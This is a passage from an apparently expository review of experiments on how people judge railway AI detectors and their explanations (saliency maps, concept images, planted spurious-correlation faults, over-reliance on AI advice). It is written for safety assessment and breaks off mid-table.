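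Participants were more lenient when a miss was very brief, but beyond two photographs its length did not matter. In the first experiment, the average rating was 68.9 when the AI missed someone in two of the ten photographs, 55.5 when it missed them in three and 57.8 when it never found them. When Müller asked participants to rate a whole sequence with a miss in plain sight, they rated it 15 points lower than the average of the ratings they had just given its ten photographs. An organisation that collects ratings from reviewers could get noticeably lower ratings by asking about video clips than by averaging ratings of single frames.

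Participants were more generous about detections they could not check. In the first experiment, some praised the AI for highlighting a distant dot that they could not recognise as a person. Every such highlight was correct, because that experiment contained no false alarms. In the second experiment, a third of the sequences contained a false alarm, but ratings of the perfect sequences stayed at 95.

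The effect of position appeared in three separate samples, so it is unlikely to be due to chance differences in who took part. However, participants in all three samples saw largely the same scenes, and Müller did not assign positions to scenes at random. For example, a person whom the AI missed in front of the train might also be lying down. The results show that different people react similarly to these sequences, but they can't establish how much of the reaction was due to position alone.

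### Whether a dangerous miss should count for more

Whether the participants were wrong is also debatable. In its slides, safe.trAIn (2025), a research project on driverless regional trains, proposes that obstacle detection should fail on no more than 1 per cent of the occasions when it is needed. The project equates this failure rate with 1 minus recall, where recall is the share of real obstacles that the system finds, and would count hits and misses according to how the safety function is defined. If that function is to find people in the train's path, missing someone far from the tracks is not a failure. The participants would then have been too strict in taking about 13 points off for such a harmless miss, but right to take off more for dangerous ones.

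Weighing misses by their danger helps an assessor judge how much a fault matters, but it is a poor way to choose which misses to study when looking for the fault. A harmless miss can have the same cause as a fatal one. If the trackside detector misses a man in a grey coat on a distant platform, it may well miss the same coat between the rails. Suppose a trial run produces 20 misses, only two of them on the tracks. An assessor who studies only those two is very unlikely to notice that nearly everyone the detector missed was wearing grey.

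### Explanations that generalise

A second study by Müller, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), gave people explanations as well as outputs. The simulated AI now had to decide whether a scene was dangerous. A heatmap marked the area it had supposedly used, and a concept-based explanation beside it showed five snippets from other photographs that supposedly activated the network in a similar way. Thirty-three participants completed 60 trials, covering six kinds of scene, five types of concept and both possible decisions. In each trial they said whether the decision was correct, rated the AI from 0 to 100, gave the concept a short label and explained their rating.

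The examples below show the five types of concept for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks. The ratings are averages over all six kinds of scene.

| Type of concept | What the five snippets showed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| Generalisation | People on the tracks doing various things | 54.8 |
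| Wrong relation | People walking, but not always on the tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People who shared only an item of clothing, such as blue jeans | 31.9 |

A generalising concept can be a good sign because the snippets indicate which scenes the network groups together. If it groups people who are walking, sitting and kneeling on the tracks, it has probably learnt that being on the tracks makes the scene dangerous, and it should also handle a person who is crawling. A network that groups only walkers may have learnt something narrower. Müller therefore predicted that participants would rate the generalisation as highly as the precise match and above the wrong action. But the generalisation scored eight points below the precise match and did not differ significantly from the wrong action.

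Participants often complained that the snippets were not precise enough or too mixed, but never that they were too precise. Müller suggests that they may have thought the AI was supposed to find the most similar pictures possible. They may also have overlooked what the people in the snippets were doing, since fewer than 40 per cent of their labels mentioned an action. Or the precise snippets may already have varied enough to satisfy them, because they showed different people in different clothes and places. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, although inattention is hard to reconcile with so many complaints about mixed snippets.

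Some of those complaints may have been fair. For a photograph of someone walking towards the tracks, the generalising snippets combined people about to step onto the tracks with people already on them. A reviewer could object that the network should distinguish between the two, because a train driver has more time to respond to one than to the other. The instructions also let participants decide how to weigh the AI's decision against its explanation, so no rating violated them.

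Whether participants agreed with the decision affected their ratings at least as much as the concept did. When the AI called a scene dangerous and participants agreed, they gave it 90.8 with a precise concept and 44.3 with an irrelevant one, such as blue jeans. When they disagreed, they gave it only 40.7 even with a precise concept, about the same as when they agreed with a decision based on an irrelevant one.

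An assessor has to treat a wrong decision very differently from a right decision made for a bad reason, because ordinary testing exposes only the first. The drop from 90.8 to 44.3 is still encouraging, because it shows that laypeople notice an absurd reason and mark it down heavily even when they like the decision.

### A trial with a repeated background

Bad reasons often combine an irrelevant feature with relevant ones. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether people notice this. They gave 59 participants 128 trials in which the concept images either kept or varied four features of the original photograph. Three were relevant to danger: the person's distance from the tracks, which way the person was turned and what the person was doing. The fourth, the background, was irrelevant. All five concept images matched the original on a feature that was "same",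 but only two or three matched it on a feature that was "varied".

Before the first trial, participants watched a five-and-a-half-minute video that used recognising a dog as its example. The video explained that concept images could be too different from the original or too similar to it, and that if they were too similar, the AI might not recognise other images.

In one possible trial, the first screen shows a person less than a metre from the rails, walking towards them, with the AI's decision, "dangerous", in red. The participant presses a button to say whether the decision is correct. A second screen adds a column of five concept images. Each shows someone walking towards the rails from less than a metre away, which suggests that the network has detected the distance, the direction and the action. But all five also have the same background as the original. The participant clicks on a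 scale from "very poorly" to "very well", and the next trial begins.

The repeated background should have raised doubts. The simulated AI followed a simple rule, in which the concept images kept whatever the network used and varied whatever it ignored. Five identical backgrounds therefore meant that the network was using the location to judge danger, and might fail at any other location. A participant who applied the warning from the video would have given higher ratings when the background varied. The actual averages were:

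| Feature | Same in all five images | Varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last was not. Participants clearly paid attention to the concept images, and they cared most about distance, the feature most closely tied to danger. They did not rate the AI lower for a repeated background.

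Participants even gave significantly higher ratings with a repeated background than with a varied one when distance and direction varied but the action stayed the same. A network would produce this pattern if it had learnt the place as a shortcut instead of learning where the person was. But the evidence for this preference is weaker than the evidence for their general indifference. A five-factor analysis like this one tests 31 effects, and one or two would be expected to look significant by chance.

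Müller and Klausing also looked at each participant separately, because the average difference could be near zero even if participants had strong but opposite preferences. Of the 59 participants, 40 gave same and varied backgrounds ratings less than five points apart. Of the other 19, 14 preferred the same background and 5 preferred varied ones.

Even those five may not have understood the warning. Each participant rated 64 trials with a repeated background and 64 with a varied one. If a participant's ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented but plausible figure), the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The averages of someone with no preference would then differ by at least five points about 16 per cent of the time. Among 59 such people, this would happen to about nine, with four or five in each direction.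 Chance alone could therefore explain everyone who seemed to prefer variation, but it can't so easily explain the 14 who preferred sameness.

Müller and Klausing suspect that participants answered an easier question than the one they were asked. To judge what a network relies on, a person has to notice what the images have in common and then ask whether the network should be using it. It is easier to check whether the images contain things that make a scene dangerous, but anyone who does that will ignore the background, because it has nothing to do with danger. Participants in the person-detection study seem to have made a similar substitution when they rated the danger of missing a person instead of the detection itself.

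The combination of several features may also have made the fault harder to see. Müller and Klausing point out that concept-based explanations did help people find faults in some earlier experiments, including faults planted in real models, but those experiments mostly used features that stand out separately, such as a watermark on a medical scan. In this study, participants had to track four features across five small pictures.

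### Whether the background was irrelevant

The experiment depends on the background being useless for judging danger, which was true of this set of photographs. Müller and Klausing took them all from a railway testing facility, where the backgrounds differed only in appearance. They acknowledge that on a working railway the surroundings do help to predict danger. For example, a person standing two metres from the rails is more likely to be in danger in a tunnel than on a platform.

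How much a repeated background reveals also depends on how common it is in the image collection. If the collection contains ten equally common backgrounds and the network ignores them, the chance that all five concept images match the original is one in 100,000, so a match would be strong evidence that the network uses the background. If 90 per cent of the photographs share the original's background, all five will match 59 per cent of the time even if the network ignores it, so a match is very weak evidence. Participants in the experiment could rely on the rule that the AI kept what it used, but an assessor of a real system would have to ask the developer how common each background was.

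In *Beyond object identification*, Müller and Schmidt (2024) show how much people who know the railway infer from the surroundings. They interviewed 33 German train drivers with 1 to 45 years of experience. Each driver looked at 15 photographs taken from a train's perspective, rated the danger of a collision, gave reasons and described what would make the scene safer or more dangerous. The drivers made 11,741 statements, an average of nearly 24 per driver for each photograph.

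About 40 per cent of the statements were about people, and almost as many were about the context: train operation, infrastructure, light and weather, and safety measures such as fences. Drivers said rain stops people from seeing or hearing a train and makes them hurry for shelter. One driver said a person in the woods would alarm him unless he knew a hiking trail ran beside the line.

When drivers discussed people, they made more statements about mental states (7.1 per cent of the total) than about location (6.9 per cent). They considered whether someone had noticed the train, knew the rules or meant to step onto the tracks. The photograph that prompted the most statements about intentions showed an abandoned pram and no people. "Where there's a pram, there's a mother," one driver explained. The laypeople who wanted the person detector to highlight a pram may have reasoned the same way, although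 highlighting prams was not the detector's task.

In the person-detection study, laypeople mostly explained their ratings by whether the AI had found or missed someone. When they considered danger, they relied almost entirely on where people were and rarely mentioned what those people were doing or might do next. These results are only roughly comparable with the drivers' because the drivers were judging scenes rather than an AI. Laypeople may have left out body language because they did not expect the AI to understand it. In the interviews, drivers were also invited to imagine changes to each scene, which would have brought out more factors than asking someone to justify a score.

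The drivers' remarks about clothing are directly relevant to the trackside cameras. They took a safety vest to mean that the wearer knew the railway and wanted to be seen, and when a vest was worn incorrectly, they wondered whether the worker took safety seriously. A vest is therefore useful information for an AI that judges danger, but for an AI that detects people it is a spurious correlation, and relying on it could lead the AI to miss someone in a grey coat, who could be killed. An assessor who sees five concept images full of orange vests needs to know which of these tasks the network performs to tell whether the vests indicate a fault.

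### From a rating to an approval

Assessors know more about overfitting than the participants did, and many would presumably recognise a repeated background as a warning sign. But the participants had been warned about this an hour or so earlier and still did not act on it. Railway knowledge could also make assessors more tolerant of an AI that relies on the background, since they have good reasons to think that surroundings matter. Müller expects AI specialists and railway specialists to disagree, with AI specialists paying more attention to what a system can do and railway specialists perhaps giving even more weight to danger than laypeople do. Müller also notes that training often fails to make people immune to biases. Nobody has yet run these experiments with either kind of specialist.

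The simulated AI also limits the inference. In Müller and Klausing's experiment, every set of photographs appeared twice, once with the decision "dangerous" and once with "not dangerous", and the concept images repeated the background in half of the trials. No single working system would behave like that, so participants were rating 128 separate results and couldn't learn how one network tended to behave. An assessor who saw the same background in every explanation from a detector would have a much better chance of noticing it. But real repetition would be less obvious. For example, Müller and Klausing describe concept images that all come from rural areas or all show sunny weather, without any scene appearing twice.

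Participants also did not have to approve or reject anything. The trials with a repeated background can be treated as a flawed system and those with a varied background as a sound one. The flawed system then scored 55.0 and the sound one 53.6, so the ratings had no useful resolution in Lee and See's sense. Sensitivity and the criterion cannot be calculated from these ratings, because both require decisions. A participant who gives an AI 55 out of 100 for one photograph might still refuse to let it control trains, and an assessor may reject a system because of a single disturbing result that hardly changes its average.

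All participants in the two studies of concept-based explanations saw the concept images before rating the AI. Neither study had a comparison group that saw only the decisions, so the studies can show which explanations led people to rate the AI more highly, but not whether seeing explanations made people better at judging the AI or more willing to approve it.

In Müller and Klausing's experiment, participants also spent less than a minute on each trial and could not ask for more evidence. An assessor suspicious of a repeated background could request a photograph of the same trespasser in the same position against a different background.

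## Experiments that test whether explanations reveal planted faults

The participants in Dresden rated a simulated AI and never had to approve or refuse it. Other researchers have deliberately trained real networks with a defect. They show people a network's outputs, with or without explanations, and ask whether the network is fit for use or how it reaches its decisions. Because the researchers planted the fault, they know the right answer.

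This experimental method comes closer to the assessor's task than the others so far, because participants judge the AI itself and can reject it. If they also judge a sound network, researchers can see whether explanations help people tell the two apart or only make them more willing to approve both. The task is still much smaller than a safety assessment, because participants usually have a few minutes, a handful of images and no way to request another test.

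### How researchers plant a fault

A researcher could plant the vest fault by putting an orange vest on every person in the training photographs and keeping orange out of the photographs without people. The network would probably learn to detect vests, but the researcher has to check, because it might have learnt the shape of a person anyway.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a fault in a network that classified birds and dogs. They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained the network on these images. When they gave it the backgrounds alone, it produced the label that went with the background 97 per cent of the time.

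Largely the same team proposed a more general check two years later. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, take images that lack the planted signal and that the network does not assign to the class linked with it. They add the signal and count how often the network switches to that class. In symbols:

spurious score = P( *f*(*x* + *s*) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

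Here *f*(*x*) is the network's label for image *x*, *s* is the signal and *j* is the linked class. If a researcher added a vest to a signal post in each of 200 photographs of empty track, and the trackside detector then reported a person in 180 of them, the score would be 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues count a network as faulty if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its score is below 0.1 for every signal and class they tested.

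### Deciding whether a dog classifier is ready to sell

For the 2020 experiment, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80 per cent of them reported some experience with machine learning. Each one played a quality-assurance tester at a start-up that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the network's label and a saliency map for each photograph. Their task was close to an approval decision. They rated whether the model was ready to be sold to customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

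The network was a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on ten breeds. Participants judged it in five conditions:

- a sound network with ordinary photographs
- a network trained with each breed on its own background, such as Chihuahuas against blue sky and pugs on a highway, and tested on similar pictures
- a network trained on randomly assigned labels
- a network whose last layer the researchers had reset to random values
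- the sound network with breeds it had never seen

Participants firmly rejected the last three, with median ratings of 1 or 2 for the network trained on random labels. They mostly cited the wrong labels as their reason and rarely mentioned the maps. Adebayo and colleagues present this as a failure to use the explanations, but relying on the labels was also sensible, because participants didn't need a heatmap to reject a classifier that kept naming the wrong breed. An ordinary accuracy test would have caught all three.

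The background fault is the one that matters for an assessor, because a network that relies on backgrounds can do well on test photographs that share them. The average ratings depended on which kind of saliency map participants saw:

| Saliency map | Sound network | Network that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

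SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

With the first two kinds of map, participants rated the faulty network 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than the sound one. This result is better than the paper's abstract suggests in saying that participants failed to identify defective models using the maps. Still, some participants recommended the faulty network, even though most of them had said that its maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected.

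Participants who saw integrated gradients rated the faulty network slightly above the sound one. They also rated the sound network about a point lower than participants who saw gradient maps did. A developer could therefore change reviewers' opinion of a network just by switching to a different kind of map.

The experiment cannot show how much the maps helped, because every participant saw them. The dogs on borrowed backgrounds may have looked odd enough to arouse suspicion even without the maps. Adebayo and colleagues add that participants may have relied on labels because dog breeds are familiar, and that people might behave differently in an unfamiliar field. An assessor of the trackside detector can also see whether there is a person in the photograph, so she too could rely on the labels.

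The saliency maps themselves did contain evidence that the network relied on the background. In a separate test on the bird and dog network, the researchers compared 15 kinds of map with a reference based on each method's map of the same background without the animal. On a similarity index where 1 means identical, scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. Against a stricter reference, which put all the weight on the background and none on the animal, 13 kinds scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two below 0.1. Saliency maps gave little help with labelling errors, however. For a network trained with a tenth of its labels wrong, the map of a mislabelled image looked much the same as the map the image had when its label was right.

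### Suspected and unsuspected faults

By 2022 the published evidence seemed contradictory. Some researchers had used explanations to expose shortcuts, such as a classifier's use of background snow to recognise wolves, while others had found that people struggled to do so. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that the successes came when someone already suspected the fault.

They tested this on 200 people, who rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, again from 1 to 5. The researchers told one group that the model might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or the predictions alone. The median ratings were:

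| What participants saw | Sound, not told | Faulty, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led the untold group to clearly reject the faulty network. A median of 3 is the middle of the scale, but a safety assessor must either approve a detector or reject it. In the told group, only participants given TCAV scores rejected the network.

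The explanations did have some effect on participants who suspected nothing. Without explanations, their median rating was 4 for both the faulty network and the sound one. With any of the three explanations, the faulty network's median fell to 3, and the paper reports all three results as statistically significant. Influential training images also lowered the sound network's median to 3, so they made participants stricter without helping them tell the networks apart. SmoothGrad and TCAV left the sound network's median at 4, which is modest evidence that they helped.

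Among participants with TCAV scores, the warning lowered the median rating by one point for both the faulty network and the sound one. On these figures, warned participants needed less evidence of a flaw before rejecting a network (a lower *c* in signal-detection terms), but were about as good at telling the two networks apart (a similar *d'*). This differs from the effect the paper's conclusion implies. The warning could still be useful, because the stricter standard happened to fall between the two networks. But medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how much of the change was caution and how much was better detection.

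Suspicion matters so much because these methods depend on what the user chooses to examine. A saliency map covers one image, so it can reveal reliance on a hospital's tag only if the tag is in that image and someone requests the map for the class that the tag predicts. With TCAV, someone has to think of the tag first. A list of influential training images reveals the reliance only if the image used to generate the list contains a tag.

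If 2 per cent of the railway's photographs contain a maintenance sign that the detector has learnt to rely on, an assessor who picks 30 photographs at random has only a 45 per cent chance of including at least one with the sign. She then has to notice that the heat map highlights it. If she already suspects the sign, she can immediately choose a photograph that contains it.

But if she already suspects the sign, she has little need for the heatmap. She could add the sign to photographs of empty track and count the false alarms, as Adebayo and colleagues did to check that their planted faults had worked. This would be more direct evidence than a heatmap. An explanation would be most valuable for a fault that nobody has thought of, but these experiments found the weakest effects for such faults.

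### Heat in the wrong place, and faults without a place

Before testing people, Adebayo and colleagues measured what the explanations contained. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs, and planted three signals in the images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a slight blur in the background. They used two networks, a small six-layer model and a ResNet-50.

When the image contained the tag, saliency maps from the faulty hand X-ray network matched a map of the tag alone fairly well, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81. For the blur, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. TCAV was also poor at detecting the blur, even when the researchers tested for it specifically. A railway could have a fault of this kind if most of its photographs of people came from one camera with a slightly soft focus, because the pictures would contain no object for a saliency map to highlight.

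The saliency maps also gave false alarms. The researchers added the tag to images and made maps for a sound network that ignored it. In the dog task, these maps scored 0.73 to 0.81 for similarity to a map of the tag alone, close to the 0.71 to 0.88 for maps from the faulty network. The index may exaggerate the similarity, since two mostly blank maps will match in their blank areas. Even so, an assessor can't conclude from a highlighted maintenance sign that the detector depends on it. TCAV was less prone to such false alarms.

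For images without the tag, the paper concludes that saliency maps do not reveal the fault, but its own figures are less clear. In the hand X-ray task, three of the four kinds of map had similarity scores of only 0.35 to 0.39 between the faulty network and the sound one, which the paper's rule of thumb classes as weak. The maps did differ, then, but an assessor would have little use for the difference because she has only the developer's network and no sound one to compare it with.

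Influential training images were more troubling because they could make a faulty network look better than a sound one to an assessor who took consistent examples as a good sign. One common measure of their quality is how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the image being examined. The faulty networks scored better on this measure than the sound ones because images with the tag all came from one class.

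If software generated the concepts automatically, people might not have to guess the fault. Adebayo and colleagues tried the first step of one such method, ACE, which cuts images into segments and treats them as candidate concepts. This step isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### Picture or caption

An assessor may know two features a network could be using and need to find out which matters more. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced TCAV, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether saliency maps can show this. They trained four image classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption printed at the bottom. For one classifier the caption always matched the picture, and for the others it was wrong at different rates. They then tested the classifiers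 on pictures without captions. If a classifier's accuracy stayed high, it had been using the picture.

Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at saliency maps from two of the classifiers. In each task they saw four images with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model, and said how confident they were. The workers got the right answer from the maps 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

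For cabs, the classifiers relied mainly on the picture. But when the captions had always been correct in training, participants thought the caption mattered more. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

The workers saw maps from two methods, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Whenever one method conveyed the right answer, the other did not. A developer who made both maps and submitted the more reassuring one could mislead an assessor without faking anything.

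TCAV scores matched the truth closely in the same experiment, but Kim and colleagues did not show them to the workers, so the experiment compares what TCAV computed with what people understood from saliency maps. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) reports a similar test of a method that shows where in an image the network has recognised a concept. Answers were correct 98 per cent of the time with that method, 72 per cent with Grad-CAM and 66 per cent with integrated gradients. However, the paper prints the prompts it used and contrasts its test with Kim's on human subjects, so the answers seem to have come from an AI model and are weak evidence of what an assessor would understand.

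### Where saliency maps helped

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports the clearest favourable results. The researchers, one of whom also worked in the research division of the French railway SNCF, reasoned that people who understand a network should be able to predict what it will do with a new image, including when it will be wrong. This kind of prediction corresponds to the projection level in Sanneman and Shah's framework.

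Each of the 1,150 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, was assigned to one condition. Participants studied five images with the network's labels, and with saliency maps if their condition included them. They then predicted the network's labels for seven new images, without maps, and repeated the cycle twice more with new images. Hiding the maps during the test prevented participants from reading the answers off them.

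A further group saw maps that marked the parts of a photograph that naturally catch the eye, whatever the network had used. Such a placebo explanation shows whether people do better merely because extra material makes them pay more attention. The researchers scored each method as follows:

utility = accuracy after training with explanations ÷ accuracy after training without them

A score above 1 means that the explanations helped. The published scores combine all three rounds.

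The first task had a fault like those in the other experiments. An InceptionV1 network separated huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass, and it misclassified half of the images shown. Participants without maps predicted its labels correctly about 62 per cent of the time, averaged over the three rounds. With Grad-CAM, accuracy rose to 82 per cent, a utility of 1.34. Occlusion (1.22) and SmoothGrad (1.20) also improved predictions significantly. The placebo maps scored 0.95, so attention alone does not explain the benefit. This supports an earlier finding in the paper that introduced LIME, where participants were better at detecting the same bias after seeing explanations.

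In the second task, participants had to work out how a network told apart the leaves of two plant families that look alike to a layperson. Three kinds of map helped, with utilities between 1.11 and 1.13. This task had no fault to find, but the result shows that people can learn a new rule from maps.

The third task used a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. No method helped participants. Those without maps averaged 60 per cent correct and those with Grad-CAM averaged 54 per cent, but the differences between the groups were not significant.

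How much the maps helped seemed to depend on how similar the highlighted areas looked in the two classes. A map shows which part of an image influences the network, but not what the network has detected there. Participants can see the difference when the map highlights snow in one picture and grass in another, but when it highlights the ears of two similar foxes, they learn only that something about the ears matters. Standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which maps helped people, and some of the most faithful methods by those measures were among the least useful. The complexity of the maps did not explain the failure with foxes either. The researchers arrived at their explanation after seeing the results, and it rests on only three tasks, so it needs further testing.

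If this is right, Grad-CAM might well expose a trackside detector that, like the husky classifier, relied on the background, such as ballast or a fence. It would be much less useful for exposing a detector that relied on vests, because the heatmap would highlight the person.

The weak link between faithfulness scores and usefulness also matters when developers choose a method. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reuses Adebayo's idea of a network with a known spurious correlation. It recommends one variant of integrated gradients as the most promising for users because that variant did better on new tests of faithfulness. Colin's results are a reason to test a method recommended on this basis with people before an assessor relies on it.

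### Concepts, readable models and maps of behaviour

Explanations that show concepts should do better with faults such as the vest, and some evidence supports this. Müller and Klausing list a 2023 study by Achtibat and colleagues among the experiments in which concept-based explanations helped people detect that a model relied on irrelevant features. They also list Adebayo's 2022 study, although only participants who had been warned clearly rejected the faulty network in that one. Müller and Klausing's own participants mostly ignored the repeated background, even though they had watched a video about overly similar concept images. The favourable findings may therefore depend on faults that stand out by themselves, such as a watermark, rather than familiar features such as a stretch of track. An orange vest that recurs in pictures of cones, tarpaulins and workers would probably be one of the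 easier faults to spot.

Another option is to avoid the problem of faithfulness by using a model that people can read directly. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) with linear models that predicted house prices by giving each feature, such as the number of rooms, a fixed weight. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary, people struggled to identify the model's mistakes from those weights. Because the weights fully define the model, unfaithful explanations cannot have caused the difficulty. This weakens the case for replacing networks with readable models solely to help reviewers find errors, although readable models have other advantages, such as letting an engineer calculate their output exactly.

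More recent work has moved from single decisions to a system's overall behaviour. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns a task by trial and error. Their method draws a graph in which each node is a group of similar situations and each arrow is an action. Each node also shows estimates of how well the agent will do its task from there and how likely it is to break a safety constraint. Participants had to pick the safer of two agents, much as an assessor might. Shefin and colleagues report that the graphs were useful for this and gave people clearer insight than explanations of single actions.

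The researchers were testing their own method, and the graph displays estimated risk directly, so participants could have chosen the safer agent by comparing the numbers without understanding why one was riskier. The estimates were also off by as much as a third in some tests, and a reviewer who relied on them would make the same error. Still, a summary of behaviour across many situations addresses a weakness that Adebayo's work exposed in saliency maps, which can miss a fault because nobody chose the right image.

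### How far the results carry over to assessors

None of these participants was a practising safety assessor. Kim's and Colin's studies used online workers, and Colin's took them only five to eight minutes. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues came closest to a professional sample, with 30 machine-learning researchers and 21 practitioners among its 200 participants, but 52 others had no familiarity with machine learning. The published medians combine all participants, so they do not show whether the experts did better.

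It is also unclear which of Adebayo's two groups an assessor resembles. Assessors know that networks can learn shortcuts, so they start out more suspicious than the participants who had no warning, but they do not know whether to look for vests, signs or a soft focus. They may already have the warned group's advantage if it came from greater strictness, but if it came from knowing what to look for, they will not have it until someone thinks of the right fault.

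InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 date from 2014 and 2015, which makes them old by the standards of AI research. Both sort whole images into categories, whereas the trackside system has to find people within a scene. A newer detector may learn different shortcuts, and newer explanation methods may show them better. But Müller and Klausing found in 2026 that the human part of the problem remains.

The experiments were probably easier than real assessments in one respect, because researchers plant strong faults to be certain the network has learnt them. A detector that reported a person for 30 per cent of the vests hung on signal posts would have counted as neither faulty nor normal under Adebayo's thresholds, and would have been excluded from the study. On a railway, a partial fault like that could pass most tests and still cause the detector to miss someone.

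## Experiments on accepting AI advice that comes with an explanation

In most experiments on explanations, participants judge a case, such as an X-ray, after seeing the AI's suggested answer, and some also see an explanation. Researchers count how often participants accept a wrong suggestion, which is called over-reliance, and how often they reject a right one.

### What these experiments can say about assessors

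Participants in these experiments are in the control-room operator's position, so the results are only indirect evidence about assessors. The results are still relevant because a safety case also presents a conclusion with reasons. When a developer claims that the trackside detector responds to the human form and supplies heatmaps as support, the assessor is in a similar position to someone reading an AI's answer and its justification. Assessors could also use AI advice themselves. For example, a tool might search 1,000 hours of test footage and list the frames in which the detector missed someone. An assessor who treated the list as complete would be relying on the tool to have found every miss.

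Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 online workers to choose the more accurate of two models that predicted Airbnb prices. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, and the New York model did better. For each model, participants saw a bar chart of the features that had supposedly influenced a prediction.

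Participants chose correctly 61.6 per cent of the time with SHAP charts and 54.8 per cent of the time with placebo charts, whose values were random. In the version of the task with more features, they chose correctly 69.5 per cent of the time with SHAP charts and 60.2 per cent with placebo charts. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with placebo charts picked the model with the lower displayed error, which was the right answer in six of the ten examples. Without the placebo group, SHAP would have appeared to improve on guessing by almost 20 points in the version with more features, but it improved on the placebo charts by about nine. None of the advice experiments below had a placebo group, so they cannot fully separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of being shown any explanation.

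### When explanations increased acceptance of wrong advice

Many earlier experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was usually much better at the task than the participants. In one experiment on identifying fake hotel reviews, people were 51 per cent accurate alone and 75 per cent accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87 per cent accurate. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise their accuracy, even if they understand none of it.

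Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Each participant either classified 50 reviews, all of beers or all of books, as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from preparation material for the American law school admission test. The AI classified 84 per cent of the reviews correctly and answered 65 per cent of the logic questions correctly. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Participants earned money for each correct answer and learnt after each review whether they had been right.

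One group worked without the AI. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's answer for reviews, and short written arguments for logic questions.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were 82 per cent accurate. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they reached 89 per cent, better than either they or the AI did alone. When they also saw highlighted words, they reached 88 per cent. Adding an explanation of any form did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the tasks.

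The average combines two opposite effects. Explanations made participants more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the AI's mistakes on book reviews obvious and learnt to rely on it less. The paper's summary that explanations increased acceptance of the AI's advice "regardless of its correctness" therefore holds for only two of the three tasks.

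The two effects can cancel out because the AI was right about 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong about eight. An explanation that raises accuracy by one percentage point on the 42 and lowers it by five points on the eight leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged.

One of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases by hand to use as explanations. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of participants who saw these phrases rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, but the group that saw the phrases was not significantly more accurate.

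The logic questions come closest to the written argument in a safety case. The preparation book explained only the correct answers, so the researcher wrote equally concise arguments for the incorrect ones. When the AI was wrong, participants read a competent argument for a false conclusion. A developer who sincerely believes that a flawed detector is sound would give the assessor a similar argument.

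### When a wrong answer was easy to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that participants in such experiments accepted wrong advice because checking the explanation took as much work as doing the task. They used mazes to test this idea, the cost-benefit account of reliance.

Each maze had four possible exits, of which one was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. In some conditions, a highlighted line showed its route. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake. The researchers varied the difficulty by using grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. In five studies with 731 online workers, they changed the cost of checking and the reward for being right:

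| Change | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
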